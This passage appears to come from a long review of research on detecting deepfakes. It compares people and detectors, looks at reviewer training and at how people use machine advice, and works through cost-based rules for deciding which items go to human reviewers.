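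In the second study, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second videos, half of them deepfakes. This time the students were right 63% of the time and the better detector only 49%. The detector caught 83% of the fakes, but it also flagged 86% of the real videos, so its verdicts did not help distinguish the two.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that movement gives people cues that detectors use less well. That may be part of the explanation, but detectors can also do very well on video. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 40 videos from the FakeAVCeleb collection to 110 people, who were right 63.3% of the time on first viewing. Detectors scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on the same videos in earlier research that Hashmi and colleagues cite.

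Detectors can also fail on still images. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, studied the kind of photograph people submit in small legal disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 authentic photographs and used each of six recent image generators to make a counterpart to every photograph. Three specialised detectors caught 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the fakes. The one that caught 1.2% appears to be the same program that scored 97% on the StyleGAN2 faces, since both papers credit it to Wang and colleagues.

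A detector's accuracy therefore seems to depend more on whether it has trained on similar material than on whether it is judging images or video. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues deliberately chose video detectors that hadn't trained on the test collection. This was a fair test of how detectors perform on unfamiliar fakes, but it doesn't show that machines are generally bad at video.

Tan and colleagues also tested 136 members of the public and four general AI models that can interpret images: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. All four were among the leading models around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better. The four models never called an authentic photograph fake in 800 attempts, but they missed more than half of the fakes. The video detectors tended to make the opposite error, flagging real items as fake. Not all machines over-flag, and whether they do depends partly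 on how much evidence a system requires before it calls something fake.

The participants made both kinds of mistake about equally often, rejecting 35.8% of the real photographs and accepting 34.6% of the fakes. Their success depended heavily on the generator. They caught 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The paper calls the second figure indistinguishable from chance, which is slightly too harsh, because someone who flagged pictures at random, at the rate the participants flagged real ones, would have caught only 35.8%. The participants had some ability to spot these fakes, but far too little for a court to rely on. The four AI models caught an average of 5.9%.

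In the table below, each accuracy figure gives equal weight to real and fake items.

| Test | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark videos (Postiglione and colleagues) | 74% | 61% (average detector) |
| Phone videos (Postiglione and colleagues) | 78% | 54% (average detector) |
| Still faces (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 49% | 97% (better of two detectors) |
| Ten-second videos (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 63% | 49% (better of two detectors) |
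| FakeAVCeleb videos (Hashmi and colleagues) | 63% | 87.5% to 97.5% (detectors in earlier research) |
| Evidence photographs (Tan and colleagues) | 65% | 66% to 79% (four general AI models) |

Video quality also affects people and detectors differently. On the benchmark videos, Postiglione and colleagues found that human accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest, while the detectors' rose only from 61% to 69%. Image noise and colour balance affected the detectors more consistently than they affected people. This makes sense if detectors rely on faint statistical traces that a cheap camera can obscure, while people look at expressions and movement. But all the quality measures together explained at most 14% of the variation in accuracy, so an operator couldn't use quality alone to decide whether a person or the machine should judge a video.

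People still catch some of the machine's errors even when the machine is more accurate overall. In the evidence study, the majority of participants was right and the majority of AI models wrong on 18.8% of the images. The reverse happened on 10.4%, and both majorities were wrong on 15.2%. Adding more AI models was a poor substitute for adding people because the models' errors overlapped. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, but if their errors had been unrelated, they would all have missed only about 10%.

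### Asking more people

Pooling worked well in the Northwestern experiment, but it can also make results worse. Soprano and colleagues had ten online workers judge each of 96 videos from two collections. Three quarters of the videos had manipulated pictures, sound or both. Individual workers wrongly flagged authentic videos 22.5% of the time. They missed fakes 55% of the time in one collection and 37% in the other.

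A majority vote reduced the share of authentic videos wrongly flagged to 8% in each collection, but this was one mistake among only 12 authentic videos. The share of missed fakes rose to 72% in one collection and 44% in the other.

Majority votes amplify whatever most people think. If ten workers each have an independent 45% chance of spotting a fake, six or more of them will spot it only about 27% of the time. This is close to the 28% of fakes that the crowd caught in the harder collection. In the easier one, individual workers spotted fakes 63% of the time. If every fake had been equally difficult, a majority would have caught about 71% of them. The crowd caught 56%, presumably because some fakes fooled nearly everybody, a problem that hiring more reviewers doesn't fix.

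Soprano and colleagues also tried a method that gave more weight to reliable workers. It reduced missed fakes to 64% and 33% but raised wrongly flagged videos to 25% and 17%. This is much the same trade-off as lowering a detector's threshold.

The workers also had trouble identifying which part of a video was fake. In the easier collection, when they flagged a video in which only the sound was fake, they blamed the picture alone 72% of the time. A broadcaster who acted on such a report might replace the footage and still air the cloned voice.

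### Training reviewers

Older training programmes mostly taught people to look for glitches, with mixed results. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary participants with "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Without training, super-recognisers identified 41% of fake faces and ordinary participants 31%, according to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*. Among other participants, who first had a short lesson on signs such as missing teeth and blurred edges around the hair, super-recognisers reached 64% and ordinary participants 51%, ScienceAlert reported.

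These gains are hard to interpret because the trained and untrained groups contained different people and the researchers tested participants immediately after the lesson. Meike Ramon, an expert in face processing who reviewed the study, wrote that the training "cannot be considered a lasting, effective intervention", as quoted in Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*.

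A newer method, described in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), had much larger effects. It drew on the finding that AI faces tend to be unusually average. They are more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real faces, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. People notice these qualities but often draw the wrong conclusion, for instance assuming that an odd-looking face is artificial.

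The researchers had 45 participants rate faces on these six qualities and told them which faces were real. Participants had to work out from the examples how the qualities differed between real and AI faces. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the training as six blocks of 96 tasks. Participants then took a test with new faces. *People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, reports that average accuracy at picking the one AI face out of three rose from 40% to 80%, compared with 33% for guessing. Every participant improved, and a control group showed that practice at the test did not explain the gains. *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* (MacLaurin, 2026) reports that a Canadian laboratory repeated the result with less than an hour of training.

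This is the best evidence so far that ordinary people can learn the task, but only for faces. All the AI faces came from StyleGAN3, and the researchers don't yet know whether the skill lasts or works on other generators. The participants learned from labelled examples, much as a detector does, so they may have the same trouble with unfamiliar fakes. Dawel and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that generative AI inherently drifts towards the average, so this sign may outlast glitches, which can disappear when a company updates its software. Even if they are right, the method wouldn't help with a fake missile strike or a cloned voice, and it might lead reviewers to suspect real people with very regular features.

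Telling people the right answer improves their accuracy only modestly. Hashmi and colleagues told participants after each judgment whether the video was real, then showed them the same videos in a different order. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on FakeAVCeleb and from 59.5% to 68.2% on a second collection. Participants missed fewer fakes, but they still wrongly flagged about a quarter of the real videos. Of the judgments that were right the first time, 18% in one collection and 20% in the other were wrong the second time.

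The experiment didn't test whether people got better at judging new videos. For repeated videos, a platform would do better to store each confirmed decision with a fingerprint of the file and look it up when the file reappears, as long as it could correct mistaken entries.

Giving reviewers more time may not help much either. In the evidence study, the fastest fifth of judgments took about 12 seconds and were right 72% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 61% of the time. Slowness probably didn't cause the mistakes, since people spend longer on difficult pictures. But when a reviewer takes a long time, that is a reason to ask for more evidence instead of trusting the answer.

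### Forensic examiners

All the experiments in this section used students, online workers or other volunteers, so they don't measure what a trained forensic examiner can do. Tan and colleagues say their accuracy figure applies only to lay people, not to judges, lawyers or examiners.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the test by Rettinger and colleagues, in which one investigator scored 94% without tools. Lay participants did far worse in most tests. But one person's score can't show how much was due to training, individual talent or easy images.

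Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite two studies of other kinds of expertise. In one, people with experience of microscope images of tissue were better at recognising artificial ones. In the other, an affinity for information technology did not help people detect deepfakes. Perhaps expertise helps when it concerns the subject of the image, but two studies are little evidence. A company that advertises "expert review" should be able to say how its own experts scored on recent fakes and on authentic items, and few buyers could work that out from the published research.

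### Evidence outside the file

Reviewers in these experiments had little information beyond the media itself and their general knowledge, which sometimes helped. One fake in the evidence study showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced raw tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. All four AI models classified it as real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1's explanation mentioned natural textures and lighting.

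Everyday knowledge can also mislead reviewers. Participants wrongly rejected 51% of the real receipts, often because of creases, warping or uneven text. But real receipts crumple, and printers misalign text. A reviewer who treats every flaw as evidence of forgery will reject a lot of authentic material.

A working reviewer can also check who sent the file, whether that person was there, and whether the weather, buildings and shadows fit the claimed place and time. Tan and colleagues note that their test left out the case files, testimony, other exhibits and chain of custody (the record of who has held an item) that courts usually rely on. A detector that examines only pixels can't use any of this, so it can't tell when an untouched photograph of an old flood is posted as today's. A reviewer who finds the picture in an old newspaper can settle the matter in a minute.

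These checks can be much more informative than another look at the image. In the evidence study, a participant's judgment of "fake" multiplied the odds that a picture was fake by only about 1.8 (65.4% divided by 35.8%). On the imaginary platform where 1% of uploads are fake, that judgment would raise the probability that an upload is fake from 1% to just under 2%. Footage of the same event from an unconnected witness could shift the odds far more, towards authenticity. Comparison with other footage of the café, rather than closer inspection of the pixels, confirmed Netanyahu's video.

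Whether a reviewer has this advantage depends on the job. A moderator who sees only the clip and must choose between two options before a timer runs out has little more to work with than the detector. Software can also search for outside evidence if its designers allow it, though the chatbots that corrected themselves in Full Fact's trial often relied on an article by a human fact-checker.

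## Does a reviewer who sees the machine's verdict improve it?

Most of those comparisons tested people and detectors separately. In advised review, the reviewer sees the detector's verdict before making a decision. That decision can be better than the reviewer's unaided judgment but still worse than the detector's verdict.

Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time alone and 78% of the time with advice from a detector that is right 85% of the time. The vendor can truthfully advertise that its tool makes reviewers more accurate by eight percentage points, but the organisation would make fewer mistakes if it used the detector's verdicts without review.

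### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made both comparisons. The meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores spread around their average), with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

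On average, people and machines together scored higher than people alone (*g* = +0.64) but lower than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined score would be higher than about 74% of the scores of people alone, but higher than about 41% of the scores of whichever was better alone.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which one research team used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

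| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own opinion over the machine's, while people who are bad at it override the machine at the wrong times.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports an updated meta-analysis in which AI agents search for new studies, extract the results and rerun the statistics. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone.

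The update applies only indirectly to detectors because it covers generative AI, such as chatbots, and excludes simple classifiers. An experiment with an ordinary deepfake detector wouldn't qualify. But the two meta-analyses agree even though they share almost no studies and cover mostly different kinds of AI, which suggests that the difficulty lies at least partly in how people use advice from any kind of machine.

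"The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because an experimenter finds out whether the reviewer or the detector is better by testing both on items with known answers. A newsroom looking at a clip from an unfamiliar generator can't do that. The same detector might be right 97% of the time on one kind of fake and hardly ever on another, so the newsroom may not know whether the detector or its reviewer is more accurate.

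### Advice about deepfake videos

The best-known experiment on media is by Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*. Participants watched ten-second videos of unknown actors and rated their confidence that each was or wasn't a deepfake. They then saw a detection model's estimate of the probability that the video was a deepfake, and could revise their rating. The model had outperformed 2,115 others in a public competition. The 304 recruited participants were right 66% of the time before seeing the model's estimate and 73% afterwards.

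On the 50 videos that participants judged, the model was right 80% of the time. Its advice closed half of the 14-point gap between people and the model, so a participant who copied the model would have been right more often than the average advised participant. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) makes the combination look better than people or the model alone because its table lists the participants' results next to the model's 65% accuracy on the competition's full set of 4,000 videos.

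Groh and colleagues report that people with the model's help were more accurate than either alone, which is true of the crowd. When the researchers averaged all the advised answers to each video, the averages separated real videos from fakes better than the model did. Individuals did worse than the model, and a single reviewer is more like one of them than like the crowd.

The effect of the advice depended on whether it was right. On the 40 videos that the model classified correctly, participants' accuracy scores, which took their confidence into account, rose by an average of 10.4%. On the other ten, where the model was wrong or undecided, they fell by an average of 2.7%. Some effects were much larger than this average: when the model gave one very blurry deepfake only a 28% chance of being fake, participants' scores fell by 18%.

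The researchers also showed participants deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, which they left out of the main results. The model gave the Kim video a 2% chance of being fake and the Putin video 8%. After participants saw these predictions, the share who correctly identified the video as fake dropped from 56% to 34% for Kim and from 70% to 55% for Putin. Groh and colleagues suggest that the model failed because it was trained on face swaps, whereas these videos had synthetic lip movements. Unlike the model, participants could also consider whether Kim speaks English or would say such a thing. The model's confident but wrong predictions evidently led some of them to give up a correct judgment, perhaps one based on this kind of knowledge.

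Everyone in the experiment knew that half of the videos were fake. In the *Diverse Misinformation* survey, viewers who weren't looking for deepfakes were right only 51% of the time. Machine advice might help such viewers more, if only by making them suspicious, but the survey didn't test that.

### Advice about fake phone calls

In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) studied voice cloning during live calls, a problem for banks and other organisations with call centres. Their system asks a suspicious caller to do something that cloning software handles badly, such as whispering or speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth. In the experiment, 91 people listened to recordings of such tasks in real and cloned voices, decided whether each voice was real, and then saw the machine's verdict. The researchers had told them that the machine was 87.7% accurate.

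Participants were right 72.6% of the time on their own and 79.4% after seeing the machine's verdict. They corrected 781 of the 1,720 judgments (45.4%) in which they had been wrong and the machine was right, but switched to the wrong answer in 216 of the 726 (29.8%) in which they had been right and the machine was wrong. The net gain of 565 correct answers out of 8,372 judgments accounts for the whole improvement.

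The paper presents this as evidence that people and machines complement each other, and the two did have trouble with different tasks. But advised participants were still about eight points less accurate than the machine. Mittal and colleagues then calculated the effect of letting the machine overrule a person whenever it was more confident, after some rescaling of its confidence. People would have kept 56% of the decisions, and accuracy would have risen to 84.5%, still below the machine's 87.7%.

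The case for keeping a person in charge of these calls therefore needs a reason other than accuracy in this test. Mittal and colleagues point out that people can retrieve a wrongly filtered email, but not a phone call after hanging up. An employee can also ask the caller another question, which participants listening to recordings couldn't do.

### Rejecting an accusation

In a related experiment on written statements, people overruled a much more accurate machine. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident were true. Each account appeared next to the judgment of a supposed lie detector. The researchers had made up these judgments so that 89% were right for some participants and 54% for others.

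The performance measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen true account. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The accurate machine scored 0.90, but the people advised by it scored only 0.76. The inaccurate machine scored 0.54 and the people advised by it scored 0.57, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

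Participants moved further from the machine's judgment when it indicated a lie than when it indicated the truth, and furthest when it indicated a lie with high confidence. Loconte and colleagues point to people's tendency to assume that others are honest and to the social repercussions of calling somebody a liar. A reviewer who has to declare a witness's video fake might feel a similar reluctance.

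I'd be careful with the title's claim that people "reject" confident accusations, though.

Someone who ignored the machine and tended to believe people would also end up furthest from its most confident accusations, and the experiment had no group without advice for comparison. Whatever the participants were doing, they made the accurate machine's judgments worse, as measured by AUC.

### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

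The participants who followed the model's wrong number on the Kim video showed automation bias, which also includes missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, is called underreliance. The same person can make both mistakes, and in these experiments underreliance often did more harm. Groh's participants adjusted their answers in only 24% of trials and reversed their verdict in 12%. The recruited participants spent a median of 22 seconds on their first answer and three seconds deciding whether to change it.

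*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people wrongly rejected or wrongly accepted a machine's answer, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. One dataset came from Groh's deepfake experiment, and the others covered medical images, online reviews, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. When the machine disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and resisted it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

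These people resisted 80% of the bad advice, but also 66% of the good advice. Advised review beats the machine only if the reviewer's correct overrides outnumber the incorrect ones. If a person is right 75% of the time, a machine is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the person is right and the machine wrong in 15% of cases (0.75 × 0.20), and the reverse happens in 20% (0.25 × 0.80). At the resistance rates above, the person would correctly override the machine in 12% of all cases and incorrectly override it in 13.2%. Accuracy would be 78.8%, slightly worse than the machine without a reviewer.

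Telling reviewers to trust the machine more wouldn't necessarily solve this, because they might accept more bad advice along with the good. Berger and colleagues therefore separate a person's willingness to take advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. The usual measure of this ability, *d′*, is 0 for someone who accepts good and bad advice equally often. The acceptance rates in the ten datasets (34% of good advice and 20% of bad) give a *d′* of about 0.4. The PITCH participants took more advice of both kinds (45% and 30%), but their *d′* also works out at about 0.4, so they were not noticeably better at telling good advice from bad.

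### Keeping the two judgments separate

Berger and colleagues tested a form of independent review they call a hybrid confirmation tree, which doesn't ask anyone to evaluate advice. A person and a machine judge the item separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

They calculated how the scheme would have performed by pairing up the unaided judgments in the ten datasets. The scheme was more accurate than advised review in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain ranged from 0.2 points for one set of product reviews to 6.6 for fake hotel reviews, and was 4.6 for deepfakes. The scheme needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases according to the main results, though the lowest figure in a supplementary table is 20%. For deepfakes, it needed one in 42% of cases.

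The two arrangements handle disagreements with the machine very differently.

| When the first person and the machine disagree | Right under advised review | Right with a second person |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| The machine is wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

Out of 1,000 cases, advised review would settle about 175 of these disagreements correctly, and the second person would settle about 210 correctly. The second person does better because the machine is usually right and a fresh judge often agrees with it, while someone who has already answered tends to keep their answer.

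But the table also shows that, over all cases in which the machine was wrong, including those where the first person agreed with it, the scheme with a second person was about 12 points less accurate than advised review. An organisation that employs reviewers mainly to catch the machine's errors might reasonably prefer advised review, even though it makes more mistakes overall.

The machines in these datasets were right 77% of the time. If the gains and losses stayed the same size, the scheme's advantage would disappear once the machine's accuracy fell to about 53%, which is roughly the average detector's accuracy on the Northwestern phone videos. The gains and losses probably wouldn't stay exactly the same. In the headlines dataset, the machine was right only 52% of the time and the scheme was still three points ahead, though the margin of error included zero.

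The comparison isn't quite even, because advised review used one person per case and the alternative sometimes used two. The second judgments came from participants who had judged the item in the ordinary way. In a real office, a second judge would know that a case had reached them because of a disagreement, which might make them more careful or more suspicious. Berger and colleagues suggest using the most skilled staff as second judges, since a weak one can make the scheme worse than advised review.

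### How accurate the scheme should be

If everyone's errors are unrelated, the scheme's accuracy depends only on *h*, the probability that a person is right, and *m*, the probability that the machine is right. The final answer is correct in three situations, shown here for *h* = 75% and *m* = 80%.

| First person | Machine | Second person | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | *h* × *m* | 60% |
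| Right | Wrong | Right | *h* × (1 − *m*) × *h* | 11.25% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | (1 − *h*) × *m* × *h* | 15% |

These add up to 86.25%, which is better than the person or the machine alone. The first person and the machine disagree on 35% of clips (15% plus 20%), so 1,000 clips would take about 1,350 human judgments. Replacing the machine with a third person would give 84.4% accuracy and take about 2,375 judgments, even if the third person judged only the clips on which the first two disagreed.

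The scheme overrules the machine only when both people contradict it. This corrects an error if the machine was wrong and introduces one if it was right, so the scheme is more accurate than the machine if it corrects more errors than it introduces. In the example, it corrects errors in 11.25% of cases and introduces them in 5%, which raises accuracy by 6.25 percentage points from the machine's 80%.

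This also gives a limit on how accurate the machine can be before reviewers start to make its results worse. For reviewers who are 75% accurate, the limit is 90%. In Groh's experiment, people were 66% accurate, which puts the limit at 79%, and the machine achieved 80%. In PITCH, people were 72.6% accurate, which puts the limit at 87.5%, and the machine achieved 87.7%. Both machines were just above the limit, so even with unrelated errors, the scheme would have roughly matched them without beating them.

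A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), found the same problem in real data. The scheme was less accurate than the machine alone in all six datasets, which included Groh's deepfakes. It beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

Accuracy counts missed fakes and wrongly flagged authentic items equally, but an organisation may consider one error worse than the other. If either the hypothetical detector or the reviewer from earlier could flag an item, they would together miss 2% of fakes and wrongly flag 14.5% of authentic items. If both had to agree to flag it, they would miss 28% of fakes and wrongly flag 0.5% of authentic items. If a second reviewer, as accurate as the first, settled disagreements, the rates would be 7.2% and 1.9%. Changing the detector's threshold also shifts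 this balance, without retraining the reviewers.

### When a second person doesn't help

The scheme needs people who can do the task. On the still faces in the study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, people were right 49% of the time and the better detector 97%. If their errors were unrelated, adding two such people would reduce accuracy from 97% to about 72%, because the second person would be right only about half the time when settling disagreements between the detector and the first person. This problem may become common. *DF26* (2026) reports that the people it tested failed to find enough evidence that recent generated videos were fake.

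A detector that does no better than chance causes less harm but wastes labour. In the same researchers' video study, people were right 63% of the time and the detector 49%. The scheme would also be right about 63% of the time, but it would need a second person for half of the videos to match one person working alone.

Shared errors are harder to notice. If a fake fools both the first person and the machine, they agree, and nobody else looks at it. Suppose the person is still right 75% of the time and the machine 80%, but 10% of items fool the machine and every person. The scheme's accuracy falls from 86.25% to 84.7%. If all of the machine's errors are on items that fool every person too, accuracy falls to 79.7%, so the organisation has paid for at least one human judgment per item and got slightly worse results than it would have from the machine alone.

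Some overlap between human and machine errors is normal. In the six datasets of the companion paper, people and machines agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. In five of the six, though, people agreed with each other more than with the machine, so a machine was a more useful second judge than another person of similar accuracy would have been. An organisation can check for overlap by having staff judge a sample of items with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistakes as the detector.

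### Explanations and heat maps

There is only weak evidence that showing reviewers the machine's reasons helps them tell good advice from bad. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from explanations or from showing the AI's confidence. The 2026 update found that human-AI combinations had a larger advantage over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

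In PITCH, some participants saw a brief reason with the verdict, for example that the speaker had failed to perform the task or that the voice was distorted. They corrected their mistakes about as often as participants who saw no reason (42.4% against 43.0%). Berger and colleagues compared their scheme with 16 versions of advised review that included explanations or other extra information. It did better than 11, about as well as two and worse than three. In a skin cancer dataset, dermatologists did no better with explanations than with advice alone.

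All three defeats came from the fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the machine 87%. There, the scheme was 6.6 points more accurate than people who saw the verdict without an explanation, but four points less accurate than people who also saw a heat map of the words that had influenced the machine. It was about as accurate as people who saw the verdict with a random heat map, which contained no information. The random map seems to have made people more accurate by making them more willing to follow a good machine, so with a bad machine it would presumably have made them less accurate.

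Simply telling people how accurate the machine was worked better than either heat map in that experiment, and beat the scheme by six points. For a detector, the figure given would have to be its accuracy on similar material, since a vendor's claim of 95% accuracy might give reviewers confidence in a tool that does no better than chance on the media they are checking.

A deepfake heat map usually colours the parts of the picture that the detector flags as manipulated. Fosco's 2023 MIT thesis, *Detecting Deepfakes with Human Help to Help Humans Detect Deepfakes*, cites earlier work in which such maps were no better than a text label at getting people to accept a detector's verdict. Fosco instead exaggerated the unnatural parts of fake videos, turning a slightly odd mouth into a grotesque one, while leaving real videos almost untouched. These "deepfake caricatures" raised people's detection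 accuracy by up to 40% compared with fakes shown without any such signal.

The caricature works well because nobody can overlook it, but that could be a problem when the detector is wrong. A viewer might see a distorted version of a real face and take the distortion as proof of a fake. The reviewer is also no longer checking the original video, so an organisation that wants an independent check on the detector should show the unaltered video as well.

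A more modest explanation would point out a specific clue. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Groh's data and found that participants made poor use of flickering faces, a clue the model used very effectively. Seeing the model's probability helped only a little, since participants couldn't tell from a number that they should look for flicker. Guo and colleagues propose explanations that draw attention to such clues but didn't test any.

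### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Another common remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the machine's verdict. Participants in Groh's experiment and in PITCH did this, and many still abandoned correct answers after seeing a wrong verdict, so it doesn't prevent automation bias. It may also encourage underreliance by giving people an answer to defend. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the verdict first, so they can't show whether deciding first made people more or less accurate.

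Recording the first judgment also helps a company evaluate its reviewers. Mittal and colleagues could count 781 corrections and 216 new mistakes only because they knew what each participant had thought before seeing the verdict. If a company stores only final decisions, it can't tell a reviewer who agrees with the detector after careful thought from one who copies it. With both judgments and a sample of items whose true status is known, it can calculate whether its reviewers are improving the verdicts and whether sending disagreements to a second person would work better.

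## Which cases should be sent to a human?

Human review takes time, and reviewers sometimes change a correct verdict to a wrong one, so not every item is worth reviewing. A system that defers some cases to a person needs a rule for choosing them, and decision theory provides a fairly simple one.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that an item is fake, taken from a well-calibrated detector. The system has three choices.

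| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Label the item as fake | (1 − *p*) × *A* |
| Leave it unlabelled | *p* × *M* |
| Send it to a reviewer | *r* + *h* |

*A* and *M* are the harms from a false positive and a false negative (*a* and *b* in the threshold rule), *r* is the cost of the reviewer's time, and *h* is the expected harm from the reviewer's own mistakes. Review is worthwhile when the expected harm from each of the first two choices is greater than *r* + *h*.

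Suppose *A* is 10, *M* is 40, and *r* and *h* are both 1, so a review costs 2. Leaving an item unlabelled costs less than a review if *p* is below 0.05, and labelling it costs less than a review if *p* is above 0.80. Items between those values should go to a person. If reviewers become scarce and *r* rises to 4, a review costs 5, and only items with *p* between 0.125 and 0.50 should go to a person.

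The original band is centred below 0.5 because missing a fake is four times as bad as a false label. A review is most valuable at *p* = 0.20, where labelling and leaving both have an expected loss of 8 and a review reduces it by 6. At *p* = 0.50, a review reduces it by only 3. A system that prioritises scores closest to 50% because they are the most uncertain would therefore send reviewers the wrong items first. If *r* + *h* is more than 8, no item is worth reviewing.

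Treating *h* as a constant is a simplification. If a reviewer is right 75% of the time on both authentic and fake items, their mistakes cost an average of 2.5 per authentic item and 10 per fake item. With *r* at 1, this reviewer should see only items with *p* between about 0.11 and 0.37. So hiring cheaper but less accurate reviewers can reduce the number of items worth sending to them.

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for when a machine should decline to answer. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, the machine rejects a case whenever the expected penalty for its best answer exceeds a fixed penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.1 for a rejection, for example, the machine should answer only when its best answer is at least 90% likely to be correct.

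*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities it uses are wrong, and proposes a separate cut-off for each category. If a detector is overconfident only when it calls media authentic, separate cut-offs would send more of its "authentic" verdicts to a person.

An organisation also can't rely on a vendor's default settings. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. Some detectors that were good at scoring fakes above real images still made poor decisions at the default threshold of 0.5. An organisation should test a detector on its own material to set the edges of the review band.

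### Learning where the reviewer is good

Chow assigns the same penalty to rejecting any case, which would be reasonable if reviewers were equally good at judging every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", in which the machine also learns where the person tends to be right. They proved that their method reduces to the older one if the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

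Their example is a machine that detects skin cancer and is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under the older method, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the machine should decide even when it is uncertain. For an illness the doctor knows well, it should defer more often than its uncertainty alone would justify. Madras and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fairness: if reviewers are biased against some group, a less biased machine should pass them fewer of that group's cases.

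In the cost rule, *h* therefore depends on the item. For example, two clips might each have a 30% chance of being fake, and labelling either would cost 7 while leaving it unlabelled would cost 12. One shows a street scene that a reviewer can compare with other footage, and reviewers are right about such scenes 95% of the time. Their expected mistakes cost about 1, so with *r* at 1 a review costs about 2, well below the 7 for labelling. The other is a voice recording, and reviewers are right about recordings of its kind only 60% of the time. Their expected mistakes cost 7.6, so a review costs 8.6, and the machine should label the clip without one.

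Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all errors are equally bad and review is free, a case should go to the expert if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer. They also show that applying this rule to a separately trained detector and a separate estimate of the expert's accuracy can fail when the detector is too simple to learn everything. In their illustration, an expert perfectly classifies a majority group of cases, and a simple classifier can do well on the minority group but not on both groups. Training the classifier alone fits it to both groups and leaves it good at neither, whereas training it together with the deferral rule can fit it to the minority and leave the rest to the expert.

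The method treats "defer" as one more category that the network can choose, and the training formula rewards the network for doing so when the expert was right. It was tested on photographs of objects, offensive language and chest X-rays, with partly simulated experts. Later work, reviewed in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), extends the approach to several experts, which would suit an organisation with separate specialists for voices and satellite images.

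Such a system would have plenty of variation to learn. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 trained student reviewers judged real and AI-generated videos. They recognised 68.6% of fakes from open-source generators but 52.9% of those from closed commercial ones. Individual reviewers recognised between 18.8% and 87.5% of the fakes they saw. Some of this spread comes from how readily they called videos fake, since the share of real videos they recognised also varied, from 13.7% to 93.3%. Sending more cases to the reviewer who catches the most fakes could therefore favour someone who calls nearly every video fake.

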